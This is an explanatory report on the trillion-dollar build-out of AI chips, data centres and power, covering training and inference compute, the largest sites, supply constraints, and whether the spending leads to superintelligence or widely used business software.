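# Can the Investment in AI Chips and Power Produce Superintelligence, or Only Business Software on a Very Large Scale?

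## What is being built, and what do people expect it to produce?

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose artificial intelligence systems of their day. A handful of companies, including OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train them on very large amounts of text, images and other data and sell access to them. This requires specialised chips, buildings to house them, and electricity, and spending has reached about a trillion dollars a year. The research firm TrendForce put the 2026 capital expenditure (spending on long-lived assets, or capex) of nine large American and Chinese cloud companies at $957 billion, slightly more than double the year before. It expects the figure to pass $1.5 trillion in 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Cloud Providers’ 2027 Capital Spending May Exceed $1.5 Trillion* (2026). Some of that money goes on things other than AI,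 but Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, also puts AI capex close to $1 trillion a year.

The spending is based on a belief that AI grows more capable as its developers use more data and computing power. In *The impending, inescapable deluge of artificial intelligence*, Satariano, Mozur and colleagues call this belief, usually known as the scaling laws, the driving force of the boom. They cite Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who expects something like ten Industrial Revolutions at ten times the speed. Others expect the same construction to produce a useful technology on the scale of the internet, with businesses as its main customers.

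### How a frontier model works

The product runs on a neural network, a very large set of numbers called weights, arranged in layers. Text or an image enters as numbers, and each layer multiplies and adds them and passes the result to the next. Most leading models use a design called the transformer, whose "attention" mechanism identifies the parts of the input that matter most to one another. The weights are set by training rather than by hand. The model produces an output, an algorithm measures the error and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it, and the cycle repeats an enormous number of times.

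The first stage is pretraining, in which a language model learns to predict the next token (a short piece of text) by training on a large share of the public internet. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, this stage takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. It produces a base model that has absorbed a great deal of information but has had little training in using it.

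In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks, its attempts are scored, and an algorithm adjusts its weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The scores can come from people's preferences or from automatic checks of whether a mathematical answer is right or a piece of code runs. Automatic checks are easy to repeat, which is one reason progress has been quick in mathematics and programming.

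Inference is running the finished model to produce output. Each token requires another pass through the network, so long outputs take more computing than short ones. This used to matter mainly for operating costs. Developers now train models to reason at length before answering, and they build agents by wrapping models in software that lets them plan, use tools and work through a task over many steps. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes much of the progress since January 2025 to work done after pretraining and to extra computing during inference, whereas earlier gains had come largely from bigger models, more data and longer pretraining.

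All of these stages consist of arithmetic, mostly multiplication and addition, and AI chips are built to do huge numbers of these operations at once. The chips turn electricity into heat, and removing the heat takes more electricity. Much of the same hardware can be used for any stage. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) divides developers' compute among research, training and inference. A company can therefore use the same data centre to make its models and to run them, and nobody can tell from the outside what the data centre will produce.

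### FLOP, H100-equivalents and gigawatts

A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is a single addition or multiplication. Construction Physics' *How Much Computing Power is in a Data Center?* estimates that training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If all eight billion people on Earth did one operation every second, they would need about 80 million years to do that many. The largest training runs probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025, according to Inside Privacy's summary of the safety report.

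FLOP measures an amount of calculation, while computing capacity is usually measured in H100-equivalents, named after a chip that Nvidia released in 2022. Epoch AI converts other chips into H100s by comparing their speed on 8-bit numbers, a low-precision format that is good enough for much AI work. Construction Physics estimates that one H100 has very roughly the computing power of 50 to 100 iPhone 16s, although the phones could not exchange data as fast as H100s do. A single H100 running at full speed on 16-bit numbers would need nearly 700 years to repeat GPT-4's training. Colossus 2, the data centre in Memphis that Epoch AI ranks first by compute, has a capacity of 1.1 million H100-equivalents.

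The size of a data centre is also measured by its power capacity, in gigawatts (billions of watts). Cook (2025), in *How much is a gigawatt?*, equates one gigawatt with the output of an average French nuclear reactor, or the consumption of about 800,000 American homes. The computing equipment at Amazon's site in New Carlisle, Indiana, which Anthropic uses, can draw slightly more than a gigawatt, not counting cooling. Epoch AI counts 19.6 gigawatts of total capacity across the 96 large sites in its database, compared with New York City's peak demand of 11 gigawatts. This comparison slightly overstates the data centres' consumption, since they typically draw only 60–80% of their capacity on average.

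### What would count as superintelligence?

People use the word "superintelligence" both loosely and strictly. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, has written that people will be able to use superintelligence "in the next few years". Daly, in *The Future is for Everyone Meta*, objects that such a claim depends entirely on what the word means. Without a standard for what counts as superintelligence, the forecast is hard to prove wrong.

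*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a paper mostly by Google DeepMind researchers, defines artificial superintelligence (ASI) as a system that outperforms large groups of human experts in virtually every domain of human activity. That is far above its standard for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is roughly the level of the median person on most cognitive tasks.

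By "large groups", the authors mean tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on a single problem for ten years. Such a group is about the size of a whole specialised research field or a big corporation. A superintelligence would reliably do better than the group, perhaps ten times faster. If the group had 20,000 experts, the system would have to outdo 200,000 years of expert labour in about one year. The experts are limited to the technology of 2010, because with today's tools they might spend the ten years building a superintelligence and give it the problem.

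The range of a system's abilities matters as much as their level. AlphaGo, which beat the best human players of the board game Go, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, fail the test because each is superhuman at only one thing. A system that solved hundreds of open problems in mathematics but could do little else would also fail. The system may consist of millions of copies working together, so the capacity to run many copies counts in its favour. It need not be all-powerful, since physical limits and the limits of computation would still apply.

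This standard is so demanding that a machine as good as a capable specialist in every field at once would not meet it. Genewein and colleagues concede that such a machine would arguably be a kind of superintelligence, somewhere between their two definitions. A forecast of "no superintelligence by 2030" could therefore be correct even if the world had changed almost beyond recognition.

### What would count as business software?

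In the other outcome, companies buy AI much as they now buy databases and office programs. It drafts documents, writes code, answers customers and reconciles accounts. People supervise it and do what it cannot. It automates many office tasks, but most jobs also include other tasks. The economy changes about as much as it did with the internet.

In *Is AI Really Eating the World?*, Dubach describes the commercial side of such a world, in which competing models grow more alike, their prices fall, and the money goes to whoever has the applications, customers and data. He says much of today's deployment adds features to existing work. This would not make AI a failure. The internet changed shopping, news and advertising, and produced some of the companies now paying for the data centres.

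There is a lot of room between the two outcomes. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said that if the scaling laws hold for another year or two, AI will be able to do huge amounts of white-collar work. That would be a far bigger event than the arrival of the web, and it requires no system that can outthink a research field. Genewein and colleagues describe a related possibility under the name Cognitive Industrialization, in which the best models stop improving but the price of running them keeps dropping. They assume, conservatively in their view, that the compute cost of a fixed job falls fourfold each year. A job that costs $1 billion today would then cost about a quarter of a million dollars in six years and a little under $1,000 in ten. Ten years is a long time to extrapolate any trend, but the point survives a large error: work that only a frontier lab can afford now would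 come within the reach of an ordinary firm. (There is also room below both outcomes, if the software turns out to matter less than the internet did.)

The investment could produce business software for several years and superintelligence later, with business subscriptions helping to pay for each larger model. Epoch AI finds that fast growth in revenue and funding has let OpenAI and Anthropic expand their computing capacity faster than the world total has grown.

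### Capability, spread and profit

People debating the boom often fail to separate three questions: how capable AI systems will become, how fast people and firms will put them to use, and whether investors will get their money back. A favorable answer to one does not guarantee a favorable answer to the others.

Better AI does not always spread quickly, even when hundreds of millions of people have access to it. OpenAI added "thinking" models, which reason before they answer, to ChatGPT, and almost a year later fewer than 1% of users were using them on any given day. The figure comes from Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, Princeton computer scientists who write the newsletter AI as Normal Technology and expect AI's effects to arrive slowly even if its capabilities advance rapidly. It dates from 2025 and describes one product, so it is a poor guide to adoption now.

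A technology can also spread widely without making a profit for its investors. Mint's *The AI spending boom is outrunning Wall Street estimates* (2026) mentions the financial historian John Turner's idea of a "useful bubble". Investors in nineteenth-century railways and the dot-com companies of the 1990s overspent, and many lost money, but their spending quickly built infrastructure that benefited everyone else. The same could happen with data centres. Modest software with loyal customers, meanwhile, can be very profitable without spreading widely.

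The size of the investment is therefore weak evidence about what it will produce. Cahn, in *AI CapEx Now Hinges on Deus ex machina*, reads the spending as an implied bet on AGI. That may be right, but a bet only shows what the person placing it hopes will happen. Mint reports that shares in Alphabet, Google's parent company, fell 7% the day after it said it might spend as much as $205 billion in 2026. Shareholders were worried about their returns, and they could have that worry whatever they thought about how intelligent AI will become.

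### Is AI "normal"?

In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, the journalist Derek Thompson (May 2026) traced most disagreement about AI policy to whether AI is a normal technology. He admires the argument that it is. Railways, cars and meatpacking also brought bubbles, monopolies, lost jobs and early safety scandals. Three and a half years after ChatGPT appeared, American economic growth was average and unemployment was below 5%. The number of radiologists and their pay were rising, although many people had expected AI to replace them. Thompson also quotes the AI researcher François Chollet, who said that AI still could not do any job that existed in 2022 from end to end without supervision.

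Thompson then asks what happens if the case is wrong. The opposing camp expects AI to take over the work of improving AI, so that each model builds a better successor. Thompson contrasts this with cars, which changed the world but never rebuilt themselves into more advanced machines. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, put the chance of AI building its own successors by 2028 at 60%.

Much of the evidence on the two sides concerns different things. Growth, unemployment and radiologists' pay reflect how widely AI is used. They would have looked much the same in May 2026 whether superintelligence was two years away or impossible, so they are weak evidence for either side. Chollet's remark is more relevant because it is about capability, though it describes one moment in a fast-moving field. Clark's 60% figure is one insider's forecast.

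Progress on this dispute requires dividing it into questions that evidence can help answer. How much compute and power does a frontier system need, and can chip factories and electricity grids supply many times more? If they can, how much more capable does each increase make the systems? Current methods may lack something that no amount of compute will provide, and the outcome would then depend on whether AI can help find it, and how soon. Forecasters have put dates on these developments, and some of the earlier dates have passed. A design for a superintelligence would still need enough hardware to run on. Customers or investors have to keep paying for however many years the work takes. If the systems do become that capable, the rest of the economy, including its laws, habits and physical plant, will still have to adapt to them.

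## How much compute and power does a frontier AI system use?

The compute needed to train a language model depends mainly on how many weights the model uses to process each token and how many tokens it trains on. A simple formula connects them:

C ≈ 6ND

C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of weights the model uses per token, and D is the number of training tokens.

### Where the 6 comes from

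In training, each token requires a forward pass and a backward pass through the network. The forward pass produces the model's prediction. It takes two FLOP per weight, because the chip multiplies each weight by an incoming number and adds the result to a running total.

The backward pass starts from the error in the prediction and works back through the layers. At each layer, the training algorithm does two calculations, each about as large as the forward one. The first finds how much each weight contributed to the error, so that the algorithm can adjust that weight. The second finds how much the layer's inputs contributed, which the algorithm uses to work out the adjustments for the previous layer. Each calculation takes two FLOP per weight, so the backward pass takes four, and the forward and backward passes together take six.

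N can be much smaller than the model's total number of weights. Many recent models are "mixtures of experts", which send each token through only a small part of the network. Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese lab Moonshot, has a trillion weights but uses only 32 billion of them for each token. For a model with these weight counts trained on 15 trillion tokens, the formula gives 6 × (32 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²), or about 2.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Using all trillion weights for every token would take about 30 times as much.

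The formula leaves out the attention mechanism's comparisons between tokens, which take a lot of compute in long texts. It also fits pretraining better than reinforcement learning, where the model must generate attempts, at two FLOP per weight per token, before it can be trained on them, and developers may discard many of those attempts.

### A worked example: Grok 4

Elon Musk's company xAI, now called SpaceXAI, released Grok 4 in July 2025. Epoch AI estimates that its training took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, roughly 24 times as much as GPT-4's. Running at 40% of their rated speed on 16-bit numbers, 200,000 H100s would take about ten weeks to do that much calculation.

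| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Useful speed of one H100 | 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second × 40% | 4.0 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second |
| Useful speed of 200,000 | 4.0 × 10¹⁴ × 200,000 | 7.9 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per second |
| Time | 5 × 10²⁶ ÷ 7.9 × 10¹⁹ | 6.3 million seconds, or 73 days |
| Power | 200,000 × 1,453 watts | 291 megawatts |
| Energy | 291 megawatts × 73 days × 24 hours | about 510 gigawatt-hours |

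The 40% figure, called utilisation, allows for the time that chips spend waiting for data from memory or from one another. At 30%, the run would take 98 days. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) assume only 15–35% for pretraining on the H800, and even less for reinforcement learning. The H800 matches the H100's peak speed but has slower memory and connections. An H100 is twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, so a developer who could do the whole run in 8-bit at the same utilisation would finish in 37 days.

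The power figure includes more than the chips. An H100 is rated at 700 watts, but its share of a server needs 1,275 watts, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). Networking and other computing equipment bring this to about 1,453 watts per chip. Cooling and electrical losses would raise the whole site's peak demand to between 350 and 410 megawatts.

These numbers are close to those of Colossus 1, xAI's first large data centre in Memphis, where it trained Grok 4. Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou (2025), of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, put the site at about 300 megawatts, with roughly 200,000 H100s and H200s and about 30,000 newer GB200s. The example is only an illustration, since xAI may have used a different number of chips for a different length of time.

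The energy estimate is probably somewhat high, because servers rarely draw their full rated power for weeks on end. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) compares the energy for Grok 4's final training with a year's use by a town of 4,000 Americans. That comparison only works if it includes fuel for cars, heating and industry as well as household electricity. Counted that way, Americans use about 80 megawatt-hours each per year, so the town would use about 320 gigawatt-hours. The example would give about the same figure if the servers drew a little over 60% of their rated power on average.

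Electricity is a small part of the cost of the run. The run takes about 350 million chip-hours, which would cost between $530 million and $1.05 billion at the rental prices Denain and Wu use ($1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour). At ten cents per kilowatt-hour, the 510 gigawatt-hours of electricity would cost about $50 million.

Somebody has probably trained a larger model than Grok 4 by now. Epoch AI's summary of its findings still listed Grok 4 as the largest known training run in September 2026, but the summary may have been out of date, because it also listed a data centre size record that Meta had broken in May. Grok-3 was the first model in Epoch AI's data to pass 10²⁶ FLOP, in February 2025, and an extrapolation of past trends gave around 30 models above that level by the start of 2027. A larger run can also go unrecorded if its developer discloses too little for anyone to estimate its compute.

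### What happens when somebody uses a model

Running a model requires only the forward pass, which takes about two FLOP per weight per token, plus the compute for attention. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) works through the process for Kimi K2.6 on a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips. In its standard case, a user sends 8,000 tokens (roughly 6,000 words, including any documents) and gets 1,000 back.

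The chips first process the prompt, a stage called prefill. All 8,000 tokens are available at the start, so the chips can process them together. The rack can do up to 720 × 10¹⁵ operations per second on 4-bit numbers, so each prompt takes about one millisecond of calculation. The rack also keeps a "KV cache", short for keys and values, which holds results that attention will use later. The cache for this prompt takes up about 280 megabytes.

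The chips must also read the model's weights from memory. At half a byte each, a trillion weights take up 500 gigabytes, which the rack can read in about 0.9 milliseconds. The rack can read them once for many users' prompts, so calculation speed is the limit during prefill.

Writing the answer, called decoding, is different because each token depends on the ones before it. The chips have to produce the 1,000 tokens one at a time and fetch the weights again for each one. The fetching takes 868 milliseconds in total, while the arithmetic for one user's answer takes about half a millisecond. With very few users, the chips could skip the parts of the network that nobody's tokens need, but they would still spend nearly all their time waiting for weights. The limit on decoding speed is memory bandwidth, the rate at which data can move between memory and the parts of the chip that calculate.

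Providers deal with this by serving users in batches. A single fetch of the weights can then produce the next token for everyone in the batch. Each additional user adds about 1.5 milliseconds of calculation, counting both the prompt and the answer, and about 0.5 milliseconds of reading from that user's own cache. The rack can also calculate one batch's prompts while it waits on memory for another batch's answers. The time to serve a batch of B users is then roughly whichever of these is longer:

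calculation: 1.5B milliseconds

moving data: 869 + 0.5B milliseconds

The two are equal at about 870 users. Adding users raises the rack's total output up to that number, but beyond it total output stays the same and everyone's answer arrives more slowly.

Heavy use of AI costs much more than heavy use of an ordinary website because, once the batches are full, more tokens require more chips. In Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch—and how will it affect chatbots?*, the compute researcher Lennart Heim estimates that ten times as many people using AI ten times as heavily would need close to 100 times the compute.

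In speculative decoding, a small model drafts several tokens ahead, and the large model checks the whole draft in one pass and keeps the tokens that match its own. Epoch AI estimates that this raises output by a factor of 1.6 to 2 overall.

### Why long contexts cost so much

A model's context is the text it works from, including the prompt, any documents and the answer so far. Attention compares each token with the tokens before it, so doubling the prompt's length roughly quadruples that part of the calculation. The cache also grows with the prompt. It takes up about 4.5 gigabytes for a 128,000-token prompt, and the chips have to read it again for each token they generate. Users can share the model's weights, but each conversation needs its own cache.

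Moonshot designed Kimi K2.6 to compress its cache, which saves a lot of memory traffic. The compression also makes attention take three to four times as much arithmetic during decoding, which is worthwhile when memory access limits the chips' speed. The useful batch size still falls from about 870 users to 130 at 25,000 tokens.

Requests from coding agents average around 25,000 tokens, and a session can reach several hundred thousand as the agent collects files, test results and a record of its own steps. An hour of agent work can therefore use far more compute than an hour of chatting with the same model.

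### How many tokens could the world produce?

Epoch AI used this model of inference to estimate how fast Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the GB200 and GB300, could have produced tokens at the end of 2025. It first compared the model with 111 real tests of Kimi K2.5, which has the same basic design as K2.6. The chips in those tests reached about 65% of their rated calculating speed and only 30% of their rated memory bandwidth. Epoch AI therefore lowered its estimate for a GB200 rack from 640,000 to 400,000 output tokens per second. There were about 27,000 GB200 racks and 21,000 of the faster GB300 racks.

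| Length of each prompt | Worldwide output |
|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 20 billion tokens per second |
| 25,000 tokens | 6 billion tokens per second |
| 128,000 tokens | 500 million tokens per second |

With each answer fixed at 1,000 tokens, making the prompt 16 times longer cuts the output by a factor of 40. Shared among everyone on Earth, the output is between 150,000 and 7 million tokens per person per month.

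The figures assume that all 3.4 million Blackwell chips do nothing except run Kimi K2.6, with weights in a 4-bit format, and that each user gets at least 35 tokens per second. In reality labs use many of the chips for research. The best closed models are also probably bigger: Epoch AI guesses that OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, is significantly larger than Kimi, so the same chips would produce fewer of its tokens. On the other hand, Blackwell made up only about 40% of the world's AI computing capacity, and the estimate leaves out the rest. It also treats each request as new, although an agent's successive requests repeat much of the same text and providers can reuse the cache. The estimate is most useful for showing how much the answer depends on context length. (Epoch AI also finds that demand for tokens is probably growing faster than the capacity to produce them.)

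H100-equivalents are a poor measure of the world's capacity to run AI agents, because they count calculating speed but not memory bandwidth. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, that capacity grew 4.6-fold in a year, while calculating capacity grew 2.6-fold.

A model is trained once, but serving it can soon take more compute than training did. Training takes about 6N FLOP per token and serving takes about 2N, so serving matches training once the model has processed three times as many tokens as it trained on. For the imaginary model with 15 trillion training tokens, that is 45 trillion. Google has said that it processes 1.2 billion tokens per second across its products, counting both prompts and answers. At that rate, 45 trillion tokens would take about ten hours. Much smaller models presumably process many of those tokens, so a frontier model would take longer to reach 45 trillion,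 but a popular one could still do so within weeks.

Answering a single chatbot message uses very little energy. Ostrovsky estimates that a free chatbot uses about 0.6 watt-hours to answer a 100-word message, including a share of the energy that went into developing the model. A microwave uses more than that in ten seconds. An average American household would have to send over 400 messages a day to raise its electricity use by 1%. Agents use much more, because they read more, reason for longer and write more.

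### How labs divide their compute

Before the final training run, researchers test ideas on smaller models, generate artificial training data and train models that they never release. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development (R&D) compute in 2024, of which only 9.6% went to the final training runs of released models. They also found that final runs took 22.6% of R&D compute spending at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, two Chinese developers that disclosed their compute spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026.

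Companies behind the frontier might need fewer experiments because they can copy what already works. MiniMax's figure fits this idea and Z.ai's does not, but three companies are too few to show whether it is right. These figures are also shares of spending. Experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so final runs probably make up a larger share of computation than of spending.

An older Epoch AI white paper, written with the electricity research institute EPRI, estimated that AI's power demand was split roughly equally among training, experiments and inference, a much larger share for training than in the company figures. The company figures are the better guide to these three developers because they are based on actual spending, but they count only final runs of released models.

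The share of compute used for R&D rather than serving users varies by company and year. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI split its compute about evenly between the two uses in 2025, after giving more to R&D in 2024. Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on R&D compute in 2025 and $2.7 billion on inference, according to press reports that Epoch AI collected.

The most recent figures come from the prospectus for Anthropic's planned share sale. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* calculates that the company spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. At most 27% of this went to serving paying customers, and perhaps another 7% to free users. At least 66% went to training, research and Anthropic's own use of its models. A year earlier, paying customers accounted for up to 44%.

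Anthropic's revenue grew 14-fold over that year, so weak demand does not explain the smaller share for customers. The company says customers consistently wanted more compute than it had available. Its customers and researchers share one pool of compute, so researchers cannot use a chip while it is serving customers.

R&D compute includes inference as well as training. A model is doing inference when it attempts tasks during reinforcement learning, generates training data or helps Anthropic's engineers write code, even though the cost appears under R&D. A lab that uses two-thirds of its compute for R&D may still use most of its chips to run models.

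Epoch AI's central estimates are that OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's superintelligence lab 1.0 million and SpaceXAI 0.6 million. The ranges overlap, and DeepMind's runs from 1.0 to 2.5 million, so it may have had more than OpenAI. Together the five probably had less than half of the world's AI compute, as Epoch AI noted in an earlier analysis. Much of the rest is used for tasks such as choosing which advertisements and videos to show people, or belongs to cloud companies that rent it to other customers.

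### The largest data centres

Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks Amazon's New Carlisle site first in November 2026, with 1,037 megawatts for computing equipment. Colossus 2 has 946 megawatts, and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, has 824. For comparison, San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average. Microsoft plans to reach 2,263 megawatts at its Fairwater site in Wisconsin in 2028.

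Epoch AI estimates these figures from building permits, company documents and satellite images of cooling equipment. It expects about 80% of its estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. The estimates for New Carlisle and Colossus 2 differ by much less than that, so either could be the larger.

Colossus 2 is well ahead in computing capacity, with 1.1 million H100-equivalents, because its chips do more computation per watt. It provides nearly 1,200 H100-equivalents per megawatt. The Trainium2 chips Amazon installed at New Carlisle provide about 750, based on specifications in Epoch AI's documentation.

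Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) estimates the site's capital cost at $35.8 billion, or about $38 billion per gigawatt. If SpaceXAI used the whole site for one training run, at the 40% utilisation of the earlier example, it could repeat Grok 4's training in about 13 days. The run would use around 300 gigawatt-hours at full rated power, compared with 510 on H100s. In 100 days, the site could do nearly eight times as much computation as Grok 4's training required. In practice, SpaceXAI shares the site with Anthropic and the coding company Cursor.

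Chinese sites get less compute for their power and money. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia has 81,000 H100-equivalents, uses 170 megawatts and cost $6.4 billion. That is about two and a half times as much power and money per unit of compute as Colossus 2. Tom's Hardware relayed a Bloomberg report, based on one unnamed source, that Z.ai had built a one-gigawatt site with only Chinese chips and switched part of it on. If those chips were as efficient as Horinger's, the full gigawatt would provide less than half of Colossus 2's compute.

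### Total power use

Ostrovsky estimates that AI computing worldwide used tens of gigawatts in mid-2026, about as much as New York state uses at its peak. Two rough calculations give similar answers. The first starts from OpenAI, which had 1.9 gigawatts and about 10–15% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. That implies a world total of 13 to 19 gigawatts at that time, excluding cooling. The second starts from the 19.6 gigawatts that Epoch AI counts at large sites. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that its database covered about 44% of the world's AI compute in September 2026. If that share also holds for power, total capacity in late 2026 is around 45 gigawatts, though average use would be lower.

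Data centres also run websites, company databases and video services. The International Energy Agency estimates that all data centres together used about 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, an average of 55 gigawatts. Our World in Data also cites an estimate from the Energy Institute, an industry body, that is much higher at 788 terawatt-hours and includes cryptocurrency mining. In the United States, AI accounts for a few percent of electricity consumption, compared with 8% for lighting and 12% for air conditioning.

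## Can chips and power keep growing this fast?

The supply of AI computing capacity is still growing very quickly, though not as quickly as in 2023. In October 2026 Epoch AI found that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. In 2023, when ChatGPT's success set off a rush for Nvidia's new H100, it grew at a rate of roughly sixfold a year. Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but the apparent slowdown is not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull between chip generations. Nvidia had just begun shipping its next generation, Rubin, and had recorded no sales of it by July.

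The total stock of chips has grown faster than the yearly additions to it, at about 3.3-fold a year since 2022 by Epoch AI's count. The stock was tiny at first, so each year's additions were large relative to it. If additions keep growing 2.5-fold a year, the stock's growth will slow towards that rate as the stock gets bigger.

The computing capacity of the largest single data centre has also grown faster than total sales. In June 2026 Epoch AI found that the record for one site had doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown about 3.3-fold a year. Colossus 1 held the record in September 2024 with 100,000 H100-equivalents, and Meta's Prometheus held it in May 2026 with 760,000, before Colossus 2 passed it with 1.1 million. Sites under construction suggest slower growth. Meta's Hyperion should have 3.7 million at the start of 2028, whereas the trend would give about 5 million. Growth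 from 1.1 million to 3.7 million in 18 months would mean doubling every ten months, although companies could still speed up other sites.

### Power and grid connections

According to Epoch AI, the power capacity of the largest site has doubled every ten months, which is growth of about 2.3-fold a year. Computing capacity has grown faster because newer chips do more calculation per watt. The two trends imply that calculation per watt has improved by about 40% a year.

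In 2024, Epoch AI expected power to be the first constraint on training. Even aluminium smelters, which are among the most energy-intensive plants, need only about a gigawatt. The United States had at least 27 power plants larger than 2.5 gigawatts, but long-term contracts probably covered much of their output, and the most recent plants above 3 gigawatts had taken about five years to build. Connecting data centres to power plants also caused disputes. Amazon had a contract for up to 960 megawatts from a nuclear plant next to its Pennsylvania data centre, and two utilities tried to cap its purchases at 300 megawatts, arguing that the arrangement avoided the shared costs of the grid.

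The 2024 analysis estimated that American data centres would have about 30 gigawatts for AI by 2030, up from 3 gigawatts at the end of 2023. They may have that much already. AI data centres worldwide have a capacity of very roughly 45 gigawatts, and Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States, which suggests about 30 gigawatts there in late 2026. This estimate is crude, and the 2024 figure was meant to be conservative, but power has clearly limited the industry's growth less than expected.

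Power could still limit the size of a single site. If the ten-month doubling continued, the largest site would pass 10 gigawatts in 2029. The Grand Coulee dam, the largest power plant in the United States, has a capacity of 6.8 gigawatts. All the data centres in Northern Virginia, the country's biggest cluster, might have about 10 gigawatts by 2030.

A developer can get around this by spreading one training run over several sites, as Google probably did for its Gemini Ultra model. The sites must constantly exchange updates to the model's weights, but Epoch AI judged that fast enough fibre links would be easier to get than the power. It also thought a company willing to pay for new gas or solar plants could have them in three to five years. The equipment to power the chips would cost about 40% as much as the chips, so expensive electricity would raise the price of training without making it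 impossible.

### Chips, packaging and memory

A finished AI chip combines a processor with stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which feed it data. A chip factory, or fab, makes the processor, and a separate process called advanced packaging joins it to the memory. In 2024 packaging and memory were the bottlenecks. Epoch AI looked at manufacturers' plans to expand both and concluded that by 2030 a single developer could probably devote 100 million H100-equivalents to one training run. Its range was 20 million to 400 million, reflecting great uncertainty about supply six years ahead.

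Chips are still scarce, and the hourly price of renting one rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026, though it is unclear from the price alone whether processors, packaging, memory or power is scarcest. But output can rise quickly. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPU AI chips, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, 65% more than in the previous quarter. The newer chips were also more powerful, so the computing capacity it shipped doubled to the equivalent of 2 million Nvidia H100 chips.

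Raising chip output much further takes years. A chip factory's most important machines come largely from one Dutch company, ASML, and take 12 to 18 months to arrive.

### Construction lead times

In 2025, Epoch AI argued that the scale of the investment would itself slow growth. Each larger step needs something that takes longer to build:

| What a lab needs | Its total investment in compute | Time |
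|---|---|---|
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about 6 months |
| Build a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Build a very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Upgrade a fab | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Build a new fab | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

Each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year of waiting. Investors want to see what the last increase earned before they pay for the next, so longer waits slow growth. On these assumptions, a lab that might have had a trillion dollars' worth of compute around 2030 would have it around 2035.

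The slowdown has not happened so far. The 2025 analysis put the growth of OpenAI's compute spending at about 2.2-fold a year. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *AI scaling* put it at threefold a year for OpenAI and fourfold for Anthropic. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, more than in the first half of the year. Large sites have also gone up faster than expected. The 2025 analysis used Hyperion as an example of a slow project, due in late 2029 or 2030, but Hyperion is now on course for 2028. Builders have taken the largest sites from empty land to operation in under two years.

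Growth will be harder to sustain once it requires new fabs, and that point may be close. Some forecasters expect OpenAI and Anthropic each to have 5 to 6 gigawatts at the end of 2026. At Colossus 2's cost per gigawatt, that is around $200 billion of compute for each company, not far below the level at which the analysis expected a lab to need new fabs.

### Are chips running out of room to improve?

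Tim Dettmers, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, thinks chips cannot keep improving this fast. In *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (December 2025), he argues that because computation is a physical process, no design can eliminate the time and energy needed to move data between memory and processor. In his view, the performance a given sum could buy stopped improving in the usual way around 2018, and chip designers have since relied on changes they can make only once. They added circuits specialised for multiplying matrices, then faster memory, and then switched to less precise numbers. Each halving of precision, from 16 bits to 8 and from 8 to 4, can roughly double a chip's speed. But a 4-bit number can take only 16 values, which leaves little room to reduce precision further. Dettmers expected the remaining gains, from making whole racks of chips work better together, to run out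 in 2026 or 2027.

The computer scientist Dan Fu replied that developers use their current chips inefficiently. If a training run gets 20% of its chips' rated speed, software that raises this to 40% would double the useful compute without new hardware.

In Epoch AI's sales data for the last quarter of 2025, a dollar spent on Nvidia's GB300 bought about 2.3 times as much performance as a dollar spent on the H100 generation. This does not refute Dettmers, because the gains he expects to end include those from lower precision and rack-scale design, and the data stop before his deadline.

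Most of the growth in computing power has come from buying more chips. If a dollar buys about 30% more computing each year, and the total computing power of new chips grows 2.5-fold, then higher spending accounts for a factor of about 1.9. If chips stopped improving, the industry could still add nearly twice as much computing power each year as the year before, as long as spending kept growing at that pace. Dettmers's argument matters more once spending levels off, because better chips would then be the main way to keep increasing the amount added each year.

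### How long can a training run usefully last?

Developers can also get more training compute by running the same chips for longer. Epoch AI found that the training time of the largest language models had grown by about 40% a year since 2020, and that longer runs accounted for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018.

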